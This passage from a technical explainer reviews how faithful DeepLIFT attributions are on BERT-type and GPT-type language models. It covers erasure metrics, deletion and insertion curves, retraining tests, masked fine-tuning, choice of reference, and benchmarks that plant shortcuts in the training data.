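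5. **Test each operation on its own.** A model that consists of a single softmax or layer normalization is small enough to check by hand. With two inputs, the exact Shapley values take only four evaluations. Testing in 64-bit arithmetic makes it easier to tell a wrong rule from a rounding error.

6. **Move the reference close to the input.** The multipliers should approach the ordinary gradient, as in Kakati and Puhan's derivative check. An operation without a DeepLIFT rule passes this test, because it uses the ordinary gradient anyway, but usually fails to give the right total for a distant reference, so a run needs both checks.

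7. **Run a second implementation.** tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* does this for DNA models, calculating scores with both tangermeme and Captum for the same sequence and shuffled references. For a transformer, a disagreement would point to an operation that the two programs treat differently. Agreement means less if both programs copied the same rule.

The convergence delta and the gradient test cannot determine how to divide joint terms, because the one-sided product rules and the symmetric rule all pass both tests.

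## Faithfulness results for DeepLIFT on BERT and GPT

Even when DeepLIFT's contributions add up to the right total, the words with the highest scores may not be the ones the model relied on. Researchers test this by removing words and measuring how the prediction changes. In most of these tests on BERT-type models, DeepLIFT has done only slightly better than a random ranking of the words, and sometimes worse. The code used for several of these results probably didn't apply DeepLIFT's rules inside attention, so the poor results are only weak evidence that a full implementation would also do poorly.

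### How the tests work

Suppose a classifier reads "the film was good" and an explanation ranks the words in the order "good", "film", "was", "the". The probabilities below are invented.

| Words the classifier sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| the film was good | 0.90 |
| film was good | 0.88 |
| film good | 0.86 |
| good | 0.80 |
| the film was | 0.55 |
| the was | 0.52 |
| the | 0.51 |
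| none | 0.50 |

Removing the top-ranked word, "good", lowers the probability by 0.35. This drop is the explanation's *comprehensiveness*, and a large drop is good because it means the prediction depended on the word.

Keeping only "good" lowers the probability by 0.10. This drop is the explanation's *sufficiency*, and a smaller drop is better. Researchers usually average both measures over several cut-offs, such as the top 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

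Some studies normalize the two measures by the fall from blanking out every word, which is 0.40 here. Normalized comprehensiveness is then $0.35/0.40 = 0.875$, and normalized sufficiency is $1 - 0.10/0.40 = 0.75$, with higher values better for both.

A *deletion curve* tracks the probability as words are removed one at a time, starting with the top-ranked word. A lower average is better. Here the values are 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which average 0.52, while removing the words in the opposite order would give an average of 0.76. An *insertion curve* starts from the blank text and adds words in order of rank, so a higher average is better. The average is 0.86 for this ranking and 0.62 for the reverse.

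These tests use only the order of the words when ranked by score. A *correlation test* also uses the sizes of the scores. It removes many random groups of words and checks whether the groups with the highest total scores cause the largest drops in the model's output.

Finally, researchers measure *agreement* between two methods, often with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If a second method swapped "good" and "film", it would reverse one of the six pairs, and tau would be $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Unrelated rankings have an average tau of zero. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement does not measure faithfulness.

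### A plain transformer on film reviews and news

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce explanations and compared it with existing methods, including DeepLIFT. The text models included a "vanilla Transformer", which follows the original 2017 design and is not BERT. One version classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and another sorted AG News articles into four topics. They ran DeepLIFT in Captum with a reference of zero.

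The table shows three of the ten measures. The correlation test removed 100 groups of ten tokens. Occlusion gives leave-one-out scores.

| Method | IMDb: deletion (lower is better) | IMDb: insertion | IMDb: correlation | AG News: deletion (lower is better) | AG News: insertion | AG News: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.599 | 0.800 | 0.019 | 0.474 | 0.813 | 0.036 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 | 0.061 | 0.545 | 0.808 | 0.119 |
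| Size of the gradient | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.050 | 0.545 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 0.119 | 0.163 | 0.811 | 0.099 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 0.021 | 0.285 | 0.816 | 0.081 |
| DeepFaith | 0.189 | 0.806 | 0.162 | 0.277 | 0.901 | 0.111 |

Guo and colleagues also ranked the nine methods on each measure and averaged the ranks. DeepLIFT's average was 6.4 on IMDb, ahead of only LIME, and 5.9 on AG News, where it tied with integrated gradients and was ahead of only one method. The text experiments didn't include a random ranking, so it's unclear whether DeepLIFT did better than chance. They also didn't include gradient times input.

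DeepLIFT's deletion score on IMDb looks poor. Removing its top words weakened the prediction only slightly more than removing LIME's did, and LIME had only ten samples to fit its model of a whole review. But DeepLIFT beat integrated gradients and occlusion on insertion. If we leave out DeepFaith and ignore ties, the order of the methods by insertion on IMDb is the reverse of their order by deletion. A faithful ranking should do well on both, so we can't tell from these two measures which method is better.

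The AG News results also contain some oddities. Integrated gradients and the size of the gradient are different calculations, but their scores are identical to three decimal places on nine of the ten measures. According to the listed settings, occlusion and feature ablation should both remove one token at a time, yet their deletion scores are 0.163 and 0.554. Elsewhere in the paper, an entire table of image results duplicates another table for a different model and dataset. The IMDb table shows no such duplication, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than any single figure in it.

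DeepLIFT's advantage in this study was speed. It took 0.85 milliseconds per AG News article, compared with 58 for integrated gradients with 20 steps.

### BERT on six sets of reviews

The other results date from 2021 to 2023. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base on six review datasets and included both a random ranking and gradient times input. They used a zero embedding as the reference for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Each cell below gives normalized comprehensiveness, then normalized sufficiency, averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Higher is better for both.

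| Reviews | Random | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (films) | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.26 / 0.41 |
| IMDb (films) | 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.36 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.25 |
| Amazon digital music | 0.13 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.41 | 0.17 / 0.39 |
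| Amazon pantry | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Amazon instruments | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.17 |

DeepLIFT did better than the random ranking on four datasets, by 0.03 to 0.09, and worse on digital music and pantry products by both measures. On the film and restaurant reviews, it did about as well as the two gradient methods. All three did much worse than scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Scaled attention's comprehensiveness averaged 0.39 over the six datasets, compared with 0.20 for DeepLIFT and 0.18 for the random ranking.

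Chrysostomou and Aletras found the same split when they tested each model on reviews from two other datasets. DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was above random in all six transfers among film and restaurant reviews, but in none of the six among Amazon product reviews. The Amazon models chose among three classes instead of two, and most of the Amazon reviews were positive. Either difference could matter, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

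### Training a new classifier on the top-ranked words

DeepLIFT did very well in another test from the same study. The researchers kept only each text's top-ranked tokens and trained a new BERT classifier on these fragments. If the fragments contain the evidence for the label, the new classifier should be nearly as accurate as one trained on whole texts. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

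| Reviews (share of tokens kept) | Whole text | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| IMDb (2%) | 91.1 | 87.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| Yelp (10%) | 96.9 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
| Amazon digital music (20%) | 70.6 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Amazon pantry (20%) | 70.2 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Amazon instruments (20%) | 71.5 | 69.7 | 45.6 | 48.6 |

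Using only the 2% of an IMDb review that DeepLIFT selected, about five words, gave an F1 score of 87.2. Only scaled attention did better overall, and its lead was usually small. The figure for integrated gradients on digital music is identical to DeepLIFT's, including the standard deviation, so it may be a copying error.

Part of DeepLIFT's lead depends on picking scattered words. When the researchers instead kept the unbroken passage with the highest total score, its lead over gradient times input shrank from 8.1 points to 1.9 on SST and from 23.1 to 7.2 on Yelp.

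These results are hard to reconcile with those on the pantry reviews, where the words DeepLIFT ranked highest did worse than random words on both erasure measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But those measures depend on the original model's response, while a retrained classifier can learn from any words that correlate with the label, whether or not the original model used them. The retraining test therefore shows that DeepLIFT finds informative words, but not that it explains BERT's predictions.

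DeepLIFT's rankings may also be unstable. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared rankings for the same texts across two models fine-tuned on different datasets. Integrated gradients and gradient times input produced strongly correlated rankings across models, but DeepLIFT's had little or no correlation. They suggest that DeepLIFT's use of a baseline is responsible, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation because integrated gradients used the same zero baseline. Two sentiment models may rely on different words, but one would expect at least some overlap between models fine-tuned on SST and IMDb, since both datasets contain film reviews.

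### How often DeepLIFT beats a random ranking

An average can hide how often a method wins, since a few large successes can outweigh many small losses. For each text, Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, recorded whether a method's ranking scored strictly higher than a random one. They used BERT for SST and AG News, SciBERT (a version of BERT trained on scientific papers) for medical abstracts, and RoBERTa for reading comprehension. The reference was again a zero embedding.

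They also proposed "soft" versions of the two erasure measures. Soft comprehensiveness zeroes part of each word's embedding in proportion to its score, instead of removing whole words. A word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its coordinates, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. Soft sufficiency keeps those proportions instead.

| Share of comparisons won against a random ranking | DeepLIFT | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
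|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.372 | 0.358 | 0.428 |
| Sufficiency | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.561 | 0.526 | 0.516 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.441 | 0.444 | 0.467 |

On the ordinary measures, a random ranking did at least as well as DeepLIFT in 63% of comparisons for comprehensiveness and 71% for sufficiency. These figures count ties against DeepLIFT, and ties can occur because both measures treat any rise in probability as no change. The same rule applied to the other methods, though, and integrated gradients beat the random ranking more often than DeepLIFT did.

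Randomly selected tokens can score higher than DeepLIFT's, as they did on one medical abstract about aliskiren, a drug for high blood pressure. DeepLIFT selected the drug's name but also repeated words such as "from" and "in", while the random selection was more varied. Removing DeepLIFT's top 20% of tokens gave a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.813, compared with 0.853 for the random selection. The soft version of the metric reversed the result, with 0.984 for DeepLIFT and 0.351 for random scores.

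DeepLIFT had the best result of the five methods on soft comprehensiveness, but its lead came almost entirely from one dataset, SST, where it won 56% of comparisons and the other methods won about 40%. On the other three datasets, it was within about two percentage points of every other method. It won only 40% on the reading comprehension data. Zhao and Aletras meant to compare the measures, not the explanation methods, and their results don't rank the methods consistently.

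### Agreement with integrated gradients and other methods

*Whatcha lookin' at?* used DeepLIFT on BERT partly because Ancona and colleagues had found it to be a fast approximation to integrated gradients. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) provide a test of that assumption on DistilBERT. They used Captum to explain the model's predictions on 500 texts from each of five datasets, with the padding token as the reference. They also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

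The table shows Kendall's tau between DeepLIFT and other methods. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers into one score per token. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the task in Quora is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, DistilBERT | LIME, DistilBERT | Attention rollout, DistilBERT |
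|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| IMDb | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| MNLI | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Quora | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| SNLI | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

On SST-2, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients ranked about 93% of word pairs in the same order for the LSTM but only 52% for DistilBERT, barely more than chance. On all five datasets, DeepLIFT agreed more with attention rollout than with integrated gradients. Results for integrated gradients on BERT-type models therefore can't be assumed to hold for DeepLIFT, at least with the software of that time.

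Even DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's rules, had a tau of only 0.45 to 0.60 with DeepLIFT on DistilBERT.

Neely and colleagues recommend against judging explanations by their agreement with one another, and they do not conclude that most of the methods are unfaithful. Several rankings might each capture part of how a model works, and if two words together create a contradiction, neither is clearly more important.

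*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) suggests checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same features and reference, and have small approximation errors before treating a disagreement as substantive. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients shared the padding reference in this experiment, so approximation error is a more likely cause. Captum had no DeepLIFT rule for the products in attention, and integrated gradients may have used too few steps.

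Missing rules are probably only part of the explanation. Captum's older design would also have used ordinary gradients inside a standard PyTorch LSTM, yet agreement for the LSTM was high on film reviews. DistilBERT's gradient probably changes more between the reference and the actual text, which would make the missing rules matter more.

### Whether the rules reached attention

None of these studies explains how its version of DeepLIFT treated attention. The software and dates give some indication.

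| Study | Model | Reference | DeepLIFT rules inside attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Plain transformer | Zero | Probably none: Captum before the 2026 rules |
| Neely and colleagues | DistilBERT | [PAD] | Probably none: Captum before the 2026 rules |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | BERT-base | Zero embedding | Unknown |
| Zhao and Aletras | BERT, SciBERT, RoBERTa | Zero embedding | Unknown |

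If a program uses ordinary gradients nearly everywhere and the reference is zero, DeepLIFT reduces to something close to gradient times input, so the two should perform alike. They do in one comparison in *UNIREX* (2021), which proposes a way to train language models to extract the words behind their predictions. DeepLIFT scored 0.195 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and gradient times input scored 0.205. On sufficiency, where lower is better, they scored 0.448 and 0.446. A method based on the gradient alone did much better on both, with 0.313 and 0.380. The similar scores for DeepLIFT and gradient times input only suggest that this reduction occurred, since two quite different rankings can also perform equally well.

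By contrast, DeepLIFT outperformed gradient times input by 27 points on IMDb in Chrysostomou and Aletras's retraining test, so the two calculations must have differed substantially. DeepLIFT's rules might explain the difference, as might a different way of combining a token's coordinates into one score.

The choice of reference may also have hurt DeepLIFT's results, since none of the four studies in the table used [MASK], which did much better than [PAD] in Enguehard's experiments.

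None of these experiments makes the comparison needed for a fair test. That would mean running two versions of DeepLIFT on the same model, texts and reference, one with ordinary gradients in attention and layer normalization and the other with the symmetric product rule and the five-step normalization rule.

### GPT-type models

The transformers tested above were all classifiers that read the whole text at once. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) states that DeepLIFT can be adapted to GPT, but its worked example uses an image of a handwritten digit. The comparisons of AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit and related methods on GPT-2 and LLaMA did not include DeepLIFT. The studies described here are not a complete survey, so other researchers may have tested DeepLIFT on GPT.

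The BERT results are a poor guide to how faithful DeepLIFT would be on GPT-2, because GPT-2 normalizes at different points in each block and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two or three classes. The erasure measures would still work if they tracked the probability of one chosen next token. For "The keys to the cabinet", a tester could replace "keys" and measure how far the probability of "are" falls, but choosing the replacement raises the same problem as choosing a reference for GPT-2.

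## How far the faithfulness tests can be trusted

A removal test treats a fall in the model's prediction as a sign that the removed words mattered. But the prediction can fall for other reasons, and removing an important word sometimes barely lowers it. DeepLIFT's weak results on BERT-type models may therefore reflect flaws in the tests as well as in the software.

### Lost evidence or strange input?

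As Sundararajan and colleagues warned, a prediction may fall only because the model never saw inputs with missing features in training.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be for images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the evidence was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

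Researchers compare each ranking with a random one, using the same replacement, but this corrects for the strangeness of the altered inputs only if both rankings produce equally strange inputs. Masking three adjectives may disturb BERT more or less than masking "the", "of" and "a". And if random removal already reduces accuracy to 0.5%, a better ranking can barely reduce it further.

### Retraining after removal

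Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR (Remove And Retrain), which removes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains new networks on the modified data and measures their accuracy. On images, the gradient and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking by this test.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" uses artificial data to justify retraining the model after features are removed. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, so removing the other 12 first should do little harm. But accuracy fell quickly unless the model was retrained. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

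The fall without retraining isn't necessarily an error, though. All 16 features shared a source of noise, and a model can use an uninformative feature to cancel that noise. Suppose $z$ determines the label, $n$ is noise, and the features are $x_1 = 2z + n$, $x_2 = z + n$ and $x_3 = n$. One model computes $z$ as $(x_1 - x_3)/2$. Setting $x_3$ to zero gives $z + n/2$, and the worse prediction correctly reflects this model's dependence on $x_3$. A retrained model can compute $z$ as $x_1 - x_2$ instead and predict just as well. Retraining therefore tests whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, not whether the original model used it.

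Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model from the one they explain. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) challenge this argument in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred finished attribution maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second kind of smoothing improved it in 74. They found the same bias in ROAD, a later variant of the test.

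The likely reason is that smoothing groups the removed pixels into patches. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left accuracy at 71% after retraining, but removing a single random rectangle of the same area reduced it to 28%, even though neither choice used the model.

These experiments covered only images, but text has a similar problem. A fixed list of words such as "great" and "awful" would probably score well in a retraining test on film reviews, even though the list contains no information about any particular model. DeepLIFT's good results in Chrysostomou and Aletras's retraining test therefore may not show that it explains the model faithfully.

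### Redundant words and joint effects

Removing one word at a time misses evidence that appears twice. In these invented figures, a review contains both "great" and "liked".

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Only "great" | 0.90 |
| Only "liked" | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

Removing "great" lowers the probability by 0.07, and removing "liked" lowers it by 0.05. These drops add up to 0.12, but removing both words lowers the probability by 0.45. A filler word whose removal lowered the probability by 0.08 would rank above both. The Shapley values are 0.235 for "great" and 0.215 for "liked", which add up to 0.45.

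When words produce an effect together, removing them one at a time has the opposite problem of counting that effect more than once. In the earlier model where "not" reverses "good", the score for "not good" is −1. Removing "not" raises it to 1 and removing "good" raises it to 0, so the single-word effects are −2 and −1. These add up to −3, although the whole phrase changes the score by only −1.

Deletion curves reduce the problem of redundancy because they eventually remove both words. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) also recompute the scores after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should move "liked" to the top. On a set of medical records with many repeated facts, masking by gradient scores beat random masking only when they recomputed the scores.

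One study tested RoBERTa and an LSTM on eight datasets and found that no explanation method was consistently best. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, which its results rarely justified. The study did not test DeepLIFT, although DeepLIFT's speed would suit the study's procedure, which recomputes scores often. A good result would still apply to repeated use of the method, whereas a user normally sees only the first heat map.

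### Teaching the model to handle masks

Another solution is to train the classifier on masked text from the start. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of each training batch intact and the other half masked at random rates between 0% and 100%. Researchers can run a removal test on the resulting model without retraining it, so they test the same model they explain.

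After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did worse with every word masked than it would have by always guessing the most common class. Masked fine-tuning removed this problem without reducing accuracy on intact text on any of the 16 datasets, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. In a statistical comparison of the model's internal activations, masked test texts also generally resembled the masked texts the model was prepared for. Such a comparison can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that none remain.

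The table shows how much further performance fell with masking guided by each method's ranking than with random masking, averaged over the whole curve. Higher is better. The second dataset, bAbI-2, consists of artificial questions.

| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
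| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

On SST-2, gradient times input did worse than random masking even though the model could handle masked text. The experiment didn't include DeepLIFT, but older DeepLIFT software with a zero reference gave results close to gradient times input on BERT. The model's unfamiliarity with masked text is therefore unlikely to explain all of DeepLIFT's weak results.

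The results from this approach describe a specially trained model and may not apply to an ordinary BERT classifier already in use. The method also does not transfer directly to GPT, which has no [MASK] token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding random mask tokens to GPT's training text while still training it to predict the next token, but they leave this to future work.

### When the reference matches the replacement

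Leave-one-out had an advantage in that experiment because it computes its scores by masking words, which is also how the test evaluates them. The search had an even bigger advantage, since it looked for the order that would do best on the test.

DeepLIFT can benefit in the same way. With a [MASK] reference, it explains the change from masked text to full text, and a test that replaces words with [MASK] measures part of that change. A method with a [PAD] reference explains a different change and may score worse for that reason alone.

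Suppose a linear model has separate weights for each position. Replacing word A with [MASK] lowers the output by 3, and replacing it with [PAD] lowers the output by 1. For word B, the drops are 1 with [MASK] and 2 with [PAD]. DeepLIFT therefore ranks A first with a [MASK] reference and B first with a [PAD] reference. The table shows how far the output falls when the top-ranked word is replaced.

| DeepLIFT's reference | Test replaces with [MASK] | Test replaces with [PAD] |
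|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 3 | 1 |
| [PAD] | 1 | 2 |

[MASK] scores better as a reference in the first column but worse in the second, so it is not better in general. Testing every reference with every replacement reveals this reversal, which a researcher who used only the first column would miss.

None of the BERT studies of DeepLIFT discussed earlier reports results for every combination of DeepLIFT reference and test replacement. Zhao and Aletras used zeros both as the reference and in their soft measures, which may have helped DeepLIFT on soft comprehensiveness. A change in the replacement token might explain why Enguehard's log-odds scores shifted even for gradient times input, which uses no reference.

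Using the same token as the attribution method's reference and as the deletion test's replacement does not guarantee a good score. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) used the end-of-text token for both, but integrated gradients still came fourth of five methods on maths problems with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

### MambaLIFT's results on images

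MambaLIFT, Kakati and Puhan's unreviewed preprint on the VMamba image classifiers, tests in detail a DeepLIFT-type method with rules for products and layer normalization. It checks summation-to-delta at 138 points in the smaller model and 194 in the larger. The largest relative error was $1.7 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic.

The faithfulness test replaced pixels in 1,000 images in order of importance, starting with either the least or the most important, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. With the average colour as the replacement, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller model and 3.81 on the larger. MambaLRP, a version of LRP for Mamba networks, scored 3.88 and 3.72, and random rankings scored about 0.01. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP.

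| Replacement | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.223 to 0.347 | 0.032 to 0.158 |
| Blurred image | 0.003 to 0.118 | −0.029 to 0.087 |

With blurred pixels, the lead no longer met the preprint's criteria for superiority on either model. With a margin of 0.10, the result was "non-inferior" on the smaller model and "equivalent" on the larger.

An experiment on a separate set of 1,000 images partly tests for circularity. It compared three references but used only average-colour replacement. Integrated gradients scored 0.32 with the matching average-colour reference, 2.11 with a blurred reference and 2.52 with random noise. MambaLIFT also did best with noise. The matching reference gave no advantage here, but the experiment doesn't show which reference is best in general, because it didn't test all three with a second type of replacement.

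The contributions of internal mechanisms were much less reliable as predictions. One such mechanism is the network's memory, which carries information from earlier parts of an image to later ones. With noise references, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the output difference to memory, averaged over 250 images. Resetting memory to its reference should therefore have lowered the output, but the output rose by 29% of the difference. With average-colour references, MambaLIFT attributed 10% to memory, and the reset raised the output by 25%. The signs agreed only with blurred references, where MambaLIFT attributed 56% to memory and the reset lowered the output by 15%.

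Contributions and interventions disagree when changes are large and parts of the network interact. For references very close to the input, they agreed to within 0.14%, so a coding error probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

A correct implementation for BERT or GPT should also satisfy summation-to-delta to within rounding error. But its contributions don't necessarily predict the effect of resetting part of the model, as the earlier example of attention weights and values showed. Text studies should also try more than one replacement, since replacing pixels differently changed a comparison between two methods.

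The size of MambaLIFT's lead doesn't carry over to BERT and GPT-2, because VMamba has no softmax attention and text has no equivalent of a blurred pixel. MambaLIFT also uses an LRP rule for its convolutional layers, which BERT and GPT-2 don't have. When DeepLIFT's Linear rule replaced it, MambaLIFT's score on the second set of images fell from 4.10 to 2.79, though MambaLRP scored only 1.89 without its own version of the LRP rule.

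### Faithful to which changes?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, proposes that an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as replacing tokens with [MASK]. It must meet two conditions. The first is agreement: the scores have to predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$,

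$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi ,$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in the logit and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change that the scores predict. The second is validity: the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs.

The definition makes the conflict between single removals and summation-to-delta explicit. For the probabilities in the "great" and "liked" example, no pair of scores can predict all three removals, because the scores would have to be 0.07 and 0.05 for the single removals but add up to 0.45 for the removal of both words. The best compromise, 0.18 and 0.16, is wrong by 0.11 for each removal. DeepLIFT requires the scores to add up to 0.45, which leaves an error of at least 0.165 for at least one single removal.

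Leave-one-out scores agree perfectly with single removals because they are defined as the effects of those removals. Whether DeepLIFT or leave-one-out is more faithful therefore depends partly on which interventions the user chooses.

Much of the existing evidence fails the validity condition, because the tests remove words and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prepare a model for missing words. Masked fine-tuning would meet the condition for BERT. For GPT-2, replacing one ordinary word with another arguably meets it too, if the result still resembles the model's training text.

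Guide Labs designed its model Steerling-8B around this definition and trained it with masks, so the definition favours that model. The definition is still useful for other models because researchers who use it must say which changes an explanation is supposed to predict. Even a model trained with masks may guess an important hidden word from its context, and masking that word would then barely change the output.

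### Tests with a known answer

A faithfulness test can avoid removing anything by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial examples to datasets of film reviews and online comments. Their simplest shortcut was a new token that determined the label. In a harder version, two tokens meant "positive" in one order and "negative" in the other, and neither token was informative alone.

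They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, BERT models trained on data containing the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. An explanation method should therefore rank the shortcut's planted tokens first.

Testing explanations against planted shortcuts is a stronger standard than comparing them with one another. In one review, the size of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, while gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest. Without a known answer, a developer can't tell which is right. In tests with planted shortcuts, several popular versions of these methods did poorly even in simple cases, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well on BERT.

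Bastings and colleagues tested gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, but not DeepLIFT. Two-token shortcuts would be a hard test for DeepLIFT. If BERT learned a shortcut with the same structure as the "not good" example, where "good" gets a score of zero, even a correct implementation of DeepLIFT could find only one of the two tokens.

A method that finds planted shortcuts can find a particular kind of evidence in a model known to use it. It may still fail to explain an ordinary review, where the evidence may be spread over many words. Removal tests can be used on ordinary reviews, but they only show how the output responds to a particular replacement. A poor removal score may therefore be caused by the replacement rather than the method, whereas a method that misses a planted shortcut has clearly failed.

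The two kinds of test can also rank methods differently, as Walker and Ewetz found with GPT-type models. They inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and checked whether each method credited the original sentences. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and omits the graph method they propose.

| Method | Credit to the original sentences (higher is better) | Deletion test (lower is better) |
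|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.204 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 | 0.161 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.223 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.230 | 0.195 |

Integrated gradients came first on one test and fourth on the other. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, context length probing came first on both tests and the two versions of integrated gradients came last.

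This test's known answer is less reliable than a planted shortcut because it assumes that the model relied on every original sentence about equally. A sentence counts as found only if its share of the credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. If three original sentences had shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the most important one would count as missed because its share is above the upper limit of 0.5.
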